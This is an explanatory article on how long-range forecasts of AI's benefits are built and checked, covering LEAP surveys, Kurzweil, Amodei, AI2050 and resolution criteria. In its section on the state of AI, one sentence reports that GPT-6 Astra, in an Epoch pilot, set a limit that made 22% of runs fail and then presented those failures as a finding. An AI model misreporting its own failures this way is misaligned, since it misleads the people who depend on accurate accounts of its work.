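# Long-Range Forecasts of AI's Benefits by 2050 and 2100: How They Are Made and How to Assess Them

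## What long-range AI forecasts say and the terms they use

Long-range AI forecasts are statements about what artificial intelligence will be able to do, and how it will change human life, several decades from now. Many of them name 2050 or 2100 and promise large benefits. The one below is an illustration, a composite of common claims and not any forecaster's own words:

> By 2050 AGI will be useful in almost every part of life, and by 2100 superintelligence running on quantum or biological computers will have ended disease and poverty.

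AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that does most mental work as well as skilled people do. Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI far beyond the best of them. The claim sounds like two predictions, one for each date, but it depends on at least five things:

1. AGI arrives.
2. AGI leads to superintelligence.
3. The hardware exists, in this case quantum or biological computers able to run such a system.
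4. People deploy the systems in almost every part of life.
5. People benefit, so much that disease and poverty end.

### How each link can fail

If AGI arrives in 2070, the first half of the claim is false because of timing alone, but thirty years remain for the rest to come true. AGI might also not arrive this century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, lists several things that could stall progress, including a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit and a public backlash. Even then, narrower systems could continue to spread and might bring some of the hoped-for medical gains.

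AGI could arrive without leading to superintelligence. The usual argument that superintelligence would follow is that AI able to do AI research would speed up the development of its own successors. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), all but two participants were comfortable discussing an "intelligence explosion" as a natural result of automating their field, though they differed widely on when it would come and how fast it would go. Their willingness to discuss it doesn't mean they forecast it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon compress six years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into two. The median AI forecasting expert put the chance at 20%, while superforecasters, people with top measured records in forecasting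 tournaments, put it at 8%. Both groups answered before the advances of autumn 2026 and might give higher estimates now. If they were right to be doubtful, the world could have AGI for decades without superintelligence, and AGI would still provide a very large supply of competent medical researchers.

The hardware link is odd because the claim could be wrong about hardware without much loss to anyone. Today's leading models run on silicon chips, and the argument about AI speeding up AI research does not depend on any other hardware. If superintelligence arrives on silicon and ends disease and poverty, the sentence is false as written. Engineers could also build excellent quantum computers that don't help run AI.

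Deployment can lag far behind capability. Sarma and colleagues separate three moments that forecasts often blur: when a system with a given ability first exists, when it becomes part of widely used products, and when it measurably changes things like productivity and jobs. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but that figure counts people who tried a product, so it does not show that the wait for productivity gains has gone away. A better reason to expect a shorter wait, which Sarma and colleagues also raise, is that sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment, which electric motors could not do.

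Even wide use of AI might not end poverty. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and is as cheap and reliable as they are. The economists' forecasts for this scenario describe a richer but more unequal US. They forecast growth of 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% without that supposition. They also expected the share of adults in work or seeking it to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of all wealth.

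In the same survey, Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run economic outcomes mostly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. The questions covered only the United States and only economic measures. But if something similar is true of the sample claim, knowing the exact date of AGI would settle less of the argument than one might expect.

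### The terms

**AGI** is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive work. An example would be a single system that could do the work of an experienced accountant, an experienced programmer and most other desk workers.

Forecasters define AGI differently, and the choice of definition can move its arrival from the recent past to the middle of the century. One of the stricter definitions comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AGI to be commercially available and to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In One Useful Thing's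 *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick defines AGI more loosely, as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. By that test, he judged Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, to be "almost" AGI. Two months earlier, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the newsletter Latent Space reported that "Greg says AGI is here", referring to OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Survey answers also vary with the definition. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 poll of AI researchers in which two descriptions of human-level AI drew typical answers 69 years apart.

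**ASI** (artificial superintelligence) is AI that is far better than the best human experts in practically every field. A system that outperformed them only in mathematics would not qualify.

A **computing substrate** is the physical medium that does the computing. A phone's substrate is silicon, and a dish of living neurons wired to electrodes would be a biological substrate.

The remaining terms concern dates and odds. A **median date** is the year by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. A forecaster whose median date for AGI is 2050 thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never, though people often mistake this for a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2050.

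A **probability distribution over dates** gives the forecaster's probability that the event will have happened by each year, as in "25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065". It is more informative than the median alone, because two people can share a median of 2050 while one is nearly sure the event will happen between 2045 and 2055 and the other would not be surprised by 2030 or 2090.

A **conditional forecast** predicts what will happen if some other event happens first. An example is "If AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the US economy will grow by 3.5% a year." This forecast doesn't include the probability that AI will surpass people at most tasks by 2030.

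All three appear in LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, and it is easy to misread. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The experts then gave dates on the assumption that this happens, and those are the dates in the example above, with a median of 2050. So 2050 is a conditional median. To get the overall chance of AGI by 2050, multiply the two:

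P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The products are approximate because the median answers to different questions may come from different people. If the overall chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it passes 50% only in the late 2050s. The chance by 2050 is closer to two in five, so "Experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates the result.

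The sample claim goes further, because it requires AGI to be useful in almost every part of life by 2050. If AGI took only ten years to spread that far, it would have to arrive by about 2040, and these figures put the chance of that at roughly one in five. A looser definition of AGI would raise that probability, and asking the panel again after the autumn of 2026 might too.

### Who makes the forecasts, and why

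Company leaders give the earliest dates. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted AI at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Leaders use such forecasts to raise money and to justify their spending. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, still advises against ignoring the forecasts in its review *Shrinking AGI timelines*, because the leaders see the next systems before anyone else and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. The companies' enormous investments are only weak evidence for the forecasts because, as Sarma and colleagues observe, the firms that spend the most are often the ones that make the boldest claims.

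Futurists and scenario writers instead tell a story of how one development might lead to the next. For example, *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, runs from current systems to AI that automates AI research. Such stories are often meant to help readers think through a sharp break from past trends, which fitted curves handle badly.

AI researchers mostly appear in this literature as survey respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the largest survey of its kind at the time, reports predictions from 2,778 of them. Researchers tend to forecast when a capability will first exist, which helps them decide what to work on next. Economists tend to forecast growth, employment and inequality, and they use the results to compare policies. Of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, 71.8% favoured retraining workers for an AI economy and 13.7% favoured a job guarantee.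 A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are forecasting different things.

Forecasting panels and platforms ask many people the same questions, and those that repeat the questions can track how opinion changes. LEAP's panel includes AI scientists, industry figures, economists and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked the panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. Metaculus, a public website that pools its users' predictions, had a median date for AGI of 2033 in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. That was two years later than the median a year earlier, although in 2020 users had thought AGI was fifty years away. Metaculus's definition of AGI includes some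 robotics and leaves out long independent projects, so the date is not directly comparable with LEAP's forecasts. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for a war they think unlikely, and not to plan around a single date.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI is now better than nearly everyone at some kinds of work and worse than a competent employee at others. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He produced the proof with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* counts the hypothesis as the latest of hundreds of long-open problems that AI has solved since September. The proof takes up about 17 million lines of Lean, a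 language that lets a computer check each step, and two organisations from the Lean community certified it the next day (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In the same month, the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for employees on any task (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round in October, the two best models satisfied 65% of the points on which Epoch would judge a person's work, but every task would still have gone back for correction. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models under test. Epoch had already dropped one task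 from the October test, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says nobody yet knows whether the ability behind the Riemann proof extends far beyond mathematics and coding.

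## Identifying how an optimistic forecast was made

The sample claim gives two dates and no reasoning. Before judging a forecast like that, it helps to find out how somebody arrived at it, because different methods go wrong in different places. Three methods are common, and many forecasts mix them:

| Method | How it works | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Extend a measured trend until it reaches some threshold | Why would reaching that threshold produce the promised result? |
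| Reasoning from bottlenecks | Assume very capable AI, then work out what would still slow progress down | Which step can't go faster, and how long does it take? |
| Working backwards | Assume a good outcome, then list what must have happened first | How likely is each condition, and would meeting them all be enough? |

### Extending a trend: Kurzweil's 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted a "singularity" in 2045, by which he meant a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability. The research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), reconstructed his calculation. It measures computing in calculations per second and runs roughly as follows:

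1. A human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion people perform about 10²⁶.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
3. The world spent over $100 billion a year on computing when Kurzweil wrote, and by 2030 it will spend $1 trillion, which is a billion lots of $1,000. The machines built each year will then add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all human brains together.
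4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶. The same trillion dollars will then add 10³⁵ a year, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
5. Kurzweil thought the early 2030s would not yet expand intelligence enough to count as a singularity, but that the billionfold level would.

Doubling once a year would not be fast enough for step 4. Starting from 10¹⁷ in 2032, thirteen doublings reach only about 10²¹ by 2045. Kurzweil assumed that the growth rate would itself keep growing, and he derived this in the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). In his model, computing power per dollar (V) is proportional to what people know about building computers (W). That knowledge grows in proportion to computing power and to the resources devoted to computing (N), which are themselves growing exponentially over time (t):

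V = c₁W

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

The solution is a double exponential, an exponential inside another exponential:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)]

In Kurzweil's data, the doubling time had shortened from three years early in the twentieth century to one year by 2005. But the result depends on the c's staying constant, meaning that a given amount of computing and money keeps producing as much new knowledge as before. If improvements get harder to find, c₂ falls and growth slows. In the appendix, the curve that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines reaches 10²⁶ per $1,000 in about 2049, which is later than the date in the main text.

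The billionfold threshold looks arbitrary. AI Impacts could not see why the events of the mid-2040s would be disruptive if those of the early 2030s were not. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) adds that Kurzweil never explains why he chose a billion rather than a million or a trillion. On his curve, computing per dollar grows a billionfold in about thirteen years, so making the threshold a thousand times higher or lower moves the date by only about four years. If computing per dollar instead doubled every two years, the same change would move the date by twenty years.

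Computing power per dollar has grown more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2023, but his own later data fell short of that by a factor of about a hundred, according to Letters from Prometheus. The same article expects $1,000 to buy 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2045, and 10¹⁹ at most. At those rates, spending $1 trillion a year on new machines would add between a hundredth of humanity's brain capacity and a hundred times that capacity each year, compared with the billion times that Kurzweil predicted. Even at the highest rate, reaching his figure would take $10¹⁹ a year, roughly 100,000 times the size of the world economy.

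A trend in computing also may not hold for technology in general. Kurzweil's book has many charts of exponential growth, but according to *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, he seems to have cherry-picked them and left out technologies that broke his law. Productivity is a broader measure, because it reflects every kind of innovation according to its economic weight. *Letters from Prometheus* notes that US productivity grew by 112% between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73% between 1985 and 2019. If progress in general were accelerating, productivity should have grown more in the second period.

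AI has kept much closer to Kurzweil's schedule than the hardware has. He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test by conversing so well that judges couldn't tell it from a person. In November 2026 Mollick already considered the best available model "almost" AGI. If human-level AI arrives roughly on time even though computing costs a hundred times more than Kurzweil expected, then the price of computing did not determine the date. Developers have also spent far more on each system and found better algorithms, and newer models of when AGI will arrive include both factors.

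Kurzweil recognised that hardware would not be enough without software. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, since the resolution of brain-scanning tools was doubling every year. But AI Impacts notes that he never turned this into a rate that could be compared with hardware progress, so his argument doesn't show that the software would be ready in time. Developers built today's leading models without copying brain scans.

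In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. He still emphasised the falling price of computing, but no longer gave numerical projections for it. His publisher, Penguin, describes the singularity as people connecting their brains directly to AI by 2045 and enhancing their intelligence a millionfold. That would require advances in brain implants, which the price of computing doesn't measure. So even if the 2005 calculation had held up, it would not show when this will happen. The sample claim has a similar problem, because the number of people who will be poor in 2100 can't be calculated from computing per dollar.

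### Reasoning from bottlenecks: Amodei's "compressed 21st century"

Instead of following a trend towards very capable AI, Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, supposed that such AI had already arrived and asked what would happen in the next five to ten years. He dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI", which he defines by these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and mathematics.
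- It can do whatever a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments.
- It works on its own at tasks that take hours, days or weeks.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment.
- Its developers can run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work separately or together.

This standard is higher than AGI but lower than ASI. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work suggest that leading models don't meet it yet.

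The essay's central idea is what Amodei calls the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task speeds up when the people or machines doing it are smarter. He compares it to an air force that has run out of planes, where hiring more pilots achieves little. He names five things that can similarly limit what intelligence achieves:

- **The speed of the physical world.** Cells take days or weeks to grow, and experiments on people often take years.
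- **Lack of data.** Biological measurements are noisy and rarely isolate the effect that a researcher wants to study.
- **Complexity.** Human metabolism has so many interacting parts that changing one of them predictably is very hard.
- **Human constraints.** Clinical trials involve regulation and bureaucracy, for example.
- **The laws of physics.** These are absolute, whereas Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of the other limits over time, for instance by inventing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments.

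He then estimates how much faster biology could go:

1. About one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR.
2. With many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast.
3. Powerful AI would supply the talent, so five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress.

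His evidence for the second step is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could edit genes. And because many discoveries don't depend on one another, AI systems could work on a large number at once.

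The arithmetic needs one more assumption. If the major discoveries account for half of all progress and the other half continues at its old pace, then making them ten times as fast gives:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, not 100. Amodei reaches the higher figure because he thinks everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries. He may well be right, but much of the slow testing in animals and patients comes after a discovery, so if his estimate is too high, this assumption is the most likely reason.

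Amodei says he didn't choose an even higher figure because researchers have to repeat some experiments several times, and each round takes a minimum amount of time. Running a thousand trials at once produces more results but doesn't make a two-year trial finish sooner. He is therefore open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one.

Amodei is less worried about clinical trials than many people are. He thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and only a very large study can measure an effect that small. Treatments that work very well can move faster, and regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. But a vaccine trial can show results quickly because people catch the virus quickly. Ageing takes decades, as he acknowledges, so researchers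 would need a faster way to tell whether a treatment for it works, and that is probably the hardest step to speed up.

Financial Express' *‘AI could make humans live up to 150 years’* lists the results Amodei hopes for, including at least 95% fewer cancer cases and deaths, reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infections, and lifespans of 150 years. Some cancers would remain, so he predicts less than the sample claim, which says disease will end, but his timetable is much faster. If he is right that the gains would take five to ten years once powerful AI exists, it could arrive as late as 2090 and still bring most of them by 2100.

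Some readers thought the essay was too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of it, one commenter saw no reason why AI would stay near the level of the best humans for five to ten years. Another argued that nanotechnology or humanlike robots could speed up the experiments themselves. Amodei partly anticipated this in a footnote, writing that AI would probably keep improving itself but that the other limits would reduce the effect.

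An Anthropic employee in the same discussion estimated about a 30–40% chance that, given powerful AI, far more radical technologies would arrive within the essay's timeframe. If they did not, the employee thought the essay's scenario would be at roughly the 80th percentile of outcomes by quality of life, with about one in five outcomes being better. Amodei presents the scenario as what could happen if everything goes right, and he gives no probability that it will.

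#### What Amodei has said since

Amodei has repeated the forecast many times, but not always with the same conditions. In late 2024 he called 2026 the earliest date for powerful AI but not necessarily the most likely, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He also said something could block it for 100 years. By January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he saw a decent chance of it within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few. A month later, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that over the previous three years the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two.

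Amodei was more careful about biology. At an Anthropic event on 30 June 2026, he said that he did not expect the great speed-up within two years but that it "might" happen a decade from then, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«كلود للبحث العلمي» نموذج مطور لتسريع الأبحاث الطبية واكتشاف الأدوية*. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports that in July he said AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year. He attributed this to the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it, and the infrastructure around research. In August he expected early signs of progress in biology and medicine in the coming months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*.

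In November 2026, Amodei made a much bolder statement in a video for people considering buying Anthropic's shares. Reece (2026), in *Disease relics*, quotes him as saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the 2024 essay counted time only from the arrival of powerful AI, and that it set different goals for each of the four. The quoted statement omits that condition. It also implies that all four will be gone before the end of 2036, which is hard to reconcile with his remark in June that the speed-up itself might come in about 2036.

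When the company made its stock-market debut later that month, Amodei again made his forecast conditional. According to Expansión's *La IA “te necesita* (2026), he said that sufficiently powerful AI working with people could compress a century of progress into a decade. He added that results so far were preliminary and that clinical trials take time. Anyone who quotes "Amodei's forecast" should therefore include the date and the condition.

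### Working backwards from a good outcome: AI2050

AI2050 is a research programme run by the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy have committed $125 million to it over five years. The programme starts from an imagined future: "It's 2050. AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial to society. What happened?" It then asks which problems people must have solved along the way and funds researchers to work on them.

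Manyika, in *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, gives ten answers, which he last updated in June 2023. James Manyika, who chairs the programme with Schmidt, words almost all of them as if people had already succeeded. By 2050 they have:

- overcome the scientific limits of current AI;
- made AI safe and reliable enough for the public to trust;
- kept increasingly powerful AI under control;
- used AI to make game-changing contributions to one or more great challenges, such as health or climate change;
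- solved the economic problems that AI causes;
- given more countries and groups a part in developing AI and a share of its benefits;
- learned to deploy AI responsibly in different settings and cultures;
- dealt with misuse and with dangerous competition between countries and companies;
- adapted governments and other institutions to keep up with AI;
- worked out what it means to be human in the age of AI.

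The list is useful for checking what a forecast has left out. The sample claim, for example, covers deployment and benefits but leaves out keeping superintelligence under control and preventing its misuse. Failure at either could stop the forecast from coming true.

The list does not show how likely the good outcome is, because the exercise takes that outcome for granted. Suppose that every item really is necessary. Then:

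P(good outcome) = P(all ten conditions met) × P(good outcome, if all ten are met)

AI2050 doesn't estimate either term on the right, though they could make a large difference. If each condition had a 90% chance and all were independent, the chance of meeting all ten would be about 35%. At 80% each, it would be about 11%. The conditions are not fully independent, since success at making AI reliable would probably help people control it, so the chance of meeting all ten would be higher than these figures. Even if people met every condition, something nobody thought to list could still go wrong.

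It is also hard to tell when a condition has been met. Manyika uses "solve" to include making dramatic advances, or making enough progress to stay well ahead of new difficulties. His examples for the first problem include the ability to generate new knowledge. Alpöge has since used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so one could argue that this part is already solved, but the list contains no rule for deciding. Such a loose definition would be a serious fault in a forecast, but it does little harm in a research agenda, because a funder only needs to know which problems deserve work. According to Schmidt Futures, Manyika said at the programme's launch that he hoped the list would "drive discovery and crowd talent into the field".

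### Checking a forecast that mixes all three

Popular articles often combine these methods without saying so. Hyzy (2025), in *How Will AI Change the World by 2050?*, a piece of branded content on the technology site Built In, begins with a trend. Hyzy writes that computing power doubles about every 18 months, and that this means a 3,000-fold increase by 2050. The article appeared in January 2025, which leaves 25 years, or 300 months:

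300 ÷ 18 = 16.7 doublings

2^16.7 ≈ 100,000

The increase over 25 years should be about 100,000-fold, more than thirty times the published figure of 3,000-fold, which would mean one doubling about every 26 months. Hyzy then says that the doubling rate is accelerating and that this raises the total to 33,000-fold. But that total means one doubling every 20 months, which is still slower than the steady rate he started with.

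Hyzy next writes of AI's "proven ability" to compress a century of progress into five to ten years. This estimate comes from Amodei's reasoning about bottlenecks, but Amodei had offered it three months earlier as a guess about what would follow powerful AI, a condition Hyzy leaves out. In July 2026, Amodei said this compression had not happened yet.

Hyzy combines this with improvements in AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and nanotechnology to get a 5.8 × 10²⁰-fold gain in "technological capability". He doesn't show how he calculated this figure. If it came from multiplying four equal improvements, each technology would have to become about 155,000 times better, which is more than either of his figures for computing. The total also has no clear meaning because a faster computer and a cheaper medical treatment have no common unit. Nobody could check in 2050 whether technology had become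 5.8 × 10²⁰ times more capable.

The rest of the article describes five possible futures, from stagnation to a world where people can preserve their consciousness, and urges readers to aim for the last. This resembles working backwards, since the article picks a goal and gives no probability of reaching it. Correcting the arithmetic would make the computing forecast about thirty times larger without making any of the five futures more likely.

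## Rewriting a vague claim so that it can be checked

People already measure poverty and disease, but not "technological capability". Even so, two people with the same evidence in 2100 could disagree about whether the sample claim had come true, because nobody has specified how little disease counts as none, or who decides. Forecasters avoid such disagreements by writing resolution criteria, which specify in advance what observations would make a forecast true or false.

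### The procedure

The rewriting takes six steps. Here they are for "ended disease".

1. Name the outcome. "Ended disease" could mean that nobody falls ill, that nobody dies of an illness, or that a treatment exists for everything. This example uses deaths, which are easier to count than illness.
2. Choose a measure, such as yearly deaths worldwide from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives a total of about 2.5 million for 2023.
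3. Set a threshold. Zero is too strict, since a single death from malaria would then make the forecast false. A tenth of the 2023 figure is 250,000.
4. Fix a date. The sample claim gives 2100, but few people now making forecasts will be around to answer for that one, so the example adds a checkpoint in 2050. The claim doesn't imply any particular figure for 2050, so the forecaster has to agree to this one.
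5. Attach a probability. Suppose the forecaster says 70%.
6. Name who decides, and from what data. Here it is the World Health Organization's estimates for 2050 as they stand at the end of 2052, because such estimates take time to appear.

The result is longer and duller than the original:

> There is a 70% chance that fewer than 250,000 people worldwide will die of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS or malaria in 2050, according to the World Health Organization's estimates at the end of 2052.

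But readers can now compare it with other forecasts. In the same LEAP survey, from June and July 2026, the median expert forecast 500,000 such deaths in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. An expert with that forecast must think the number will probably not be below 250,000. So the imaginary forecaster is more optimistic than the median expert is even about a world with rapid AI progress. This was hard to see when the claim was only about "ending disease".

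Choosing an outcome because data on it already exist tends to produce a testable statement about something the forecaster never claimed.

The probability is often the hardest part to pin down, because most published claims don't state one. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* infers a probability from the wording and scores that, a method it applies to fourteen documents on complex political subjects. The inferred figure depends partly on the reader's judgment, so it is better to ask the forecaster where possible. The answer can also depend on how the question is asked. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, cites a 2023 survey on human extinction by 2100 in which people who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%, while people who answered in the form "1 in X", with examples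 of rare events to guide them, gave 1 in 15 million.

### Several versions of "ended disease" and "ended poverty"

One measure can't cover everything that people mean by disease or poverty. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a forecaster could reasonably choose others.

| Measure, worldwide | In 2050 | In 2100 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria | Under 250,000 | Under 25,000 | Every other disease, including cancer and dementia |
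| Chance of dying of a disease before age 70, at that year's death rates | At most half the 2023 level | Under 1% | Illness after 70, and illness that doesn't kill |
| Average years of life spent in poor health | At most half the 2023 level | Under one year | Gaps between rich and poor countries |
| Share of people living on less than $3 a day, at 2021 prices | Under 2% | Under 0.1% | Anyone living on $3.10 |
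| Share of people living on less than $8.30 a day, at 2021 prices | Under 20% | Under 1% | Clean water, schools and other things that income may not buy locally |
| Share of people with less than half their own country's median income | Under 10% | Under 2% | Whether living standards are rising or falling |

The World Bank sets its line for extreme poverty at $3 a day and its poverty line for upper-middle-income countries at $8.30. The choice of line can determine whether a claim about poverty is true. If everyone on earth had $4 a day, extreme poverty would have ended, but everyone would still be poor by the $8.30 line. Evidence Action, a charity, writes of "3.5 billion people living in poverty globally", a count that is possible only with a line far above $3.

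The chance of dying of a disease before 70 and the $8.30 line are probably the measures closest to what people mean by the sample claim. Forecasts for the three infectious diseases are better known, but those diseases are a small part of what "disease" covers.

The first half of the claim, that AGI will be useful in almost every part of life by 2050, needs a separate test. One possible test is whether at least 80% of adults in a worldwide survey use AI in most weeks for at least five of these six activities: paid work, study, health, money, travel and housework. This test leaves out whether the AI is AGI, which a survey of users can't settle.

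### Choices that change the answer

The wording "by 2050" works well for something that happens once, such as the first AGI, but poverty can end and come back. Longview Philanthropy estimates that $258 billion would keep everyone out of extreme poverty for one year. If donors paid that in 2041 and then stopped, extreme poverty would have ended "by 2050" but might be widespread again in 2050. With "in 2050", one pandemic or crop failure could make a broadly correct forecast false. Forecasting the average over 2048 to 2052 would deal with both problems.

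A claim that AI will make a disease curable is much weaker than a claim that people will stop dying of it. Doctors have been able to cure most tuberculosis with antibiotics for decades, yet it still kills more than a million people a year. Forecasters sometimes choose the weaker version on purpose. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a LEAP question about progress by 2030 in which a capability counts once some AI system can perform the task as reliably as a professional and for no more than the professional's pay, even if nobody is using it. That suits a question about technology, but the sample claim is that people will actually be healthier.

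*A level or a difference.* Longview's estimate also shows that people could end extreme poverty for a time without AI, so a forecast can come true for reasons unrelated to its argument. LEAP's experts gave separate forecasts for different speeds of AI progress. They expected the three infectious diseases to cause 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Deaths would be 2 million lower than in 2023 in the rapid case, but 850,000 of that fall would also happen in the slow case. The remaining 1.15 million is the benefit of faster AI progress, not the whole benefit of AI, because the slow case also includes some AI.

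Most people want to know the difference between the two worlds, but nobody will observe it because only one of them will exist. An assessor can at best score the level and compare it with a forecast of the slower world written beforehand.

The data needed to check a forecast may disappear before 2100. The World Health Organization may no longer exist, or may classify diseases differently. The World Bank has already raised its extreme poverty line several times. Murphy and colleagues, whose questions run only to 2040, planned for such changes. If the makers of a mathematics test change its questions, the institute will try to have AI models tested on the original version. If nobody repeats a study of how many scientific papers mention AI, the institute will repeat it or pay somebody to. For 2100, the criteria should include a second and third choice of source, and the full definition of each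 measure so that other people could reconstruct it. It also helps to say what happens if every source fails, and cancelling the forecast is fairer than counting it as false.

### Deciding outcomes that no statistic captures

Some outcomes need a judge. An institution that already has rules is an obvious choice, but its rules serve its own purposes. LEAP asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, but AI has already solved two, the second being the Riemann hypothesis in November. For the first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations,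 which describe the flow of fluids, sometimes break down.

The question for 2027 could still resolve to "No" even if AI has solved one of these problems by then. LEAP's criteria require credible reports from the Clay institute that somebody has found a solution. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute will not consider a solution until at least two years after its publication in a suitable outlet, and mathematicians must also have generally accepted it. The institute therefore could not consider a solution published in September 2026 until September 2028 at the earliest. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, has called the Riemann announcement one "of historic significance", according to the International Business Times, but whether that counts as a report of a solution is a matter of judgement. On the prize, he told the BBC "We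 haven't decided", according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

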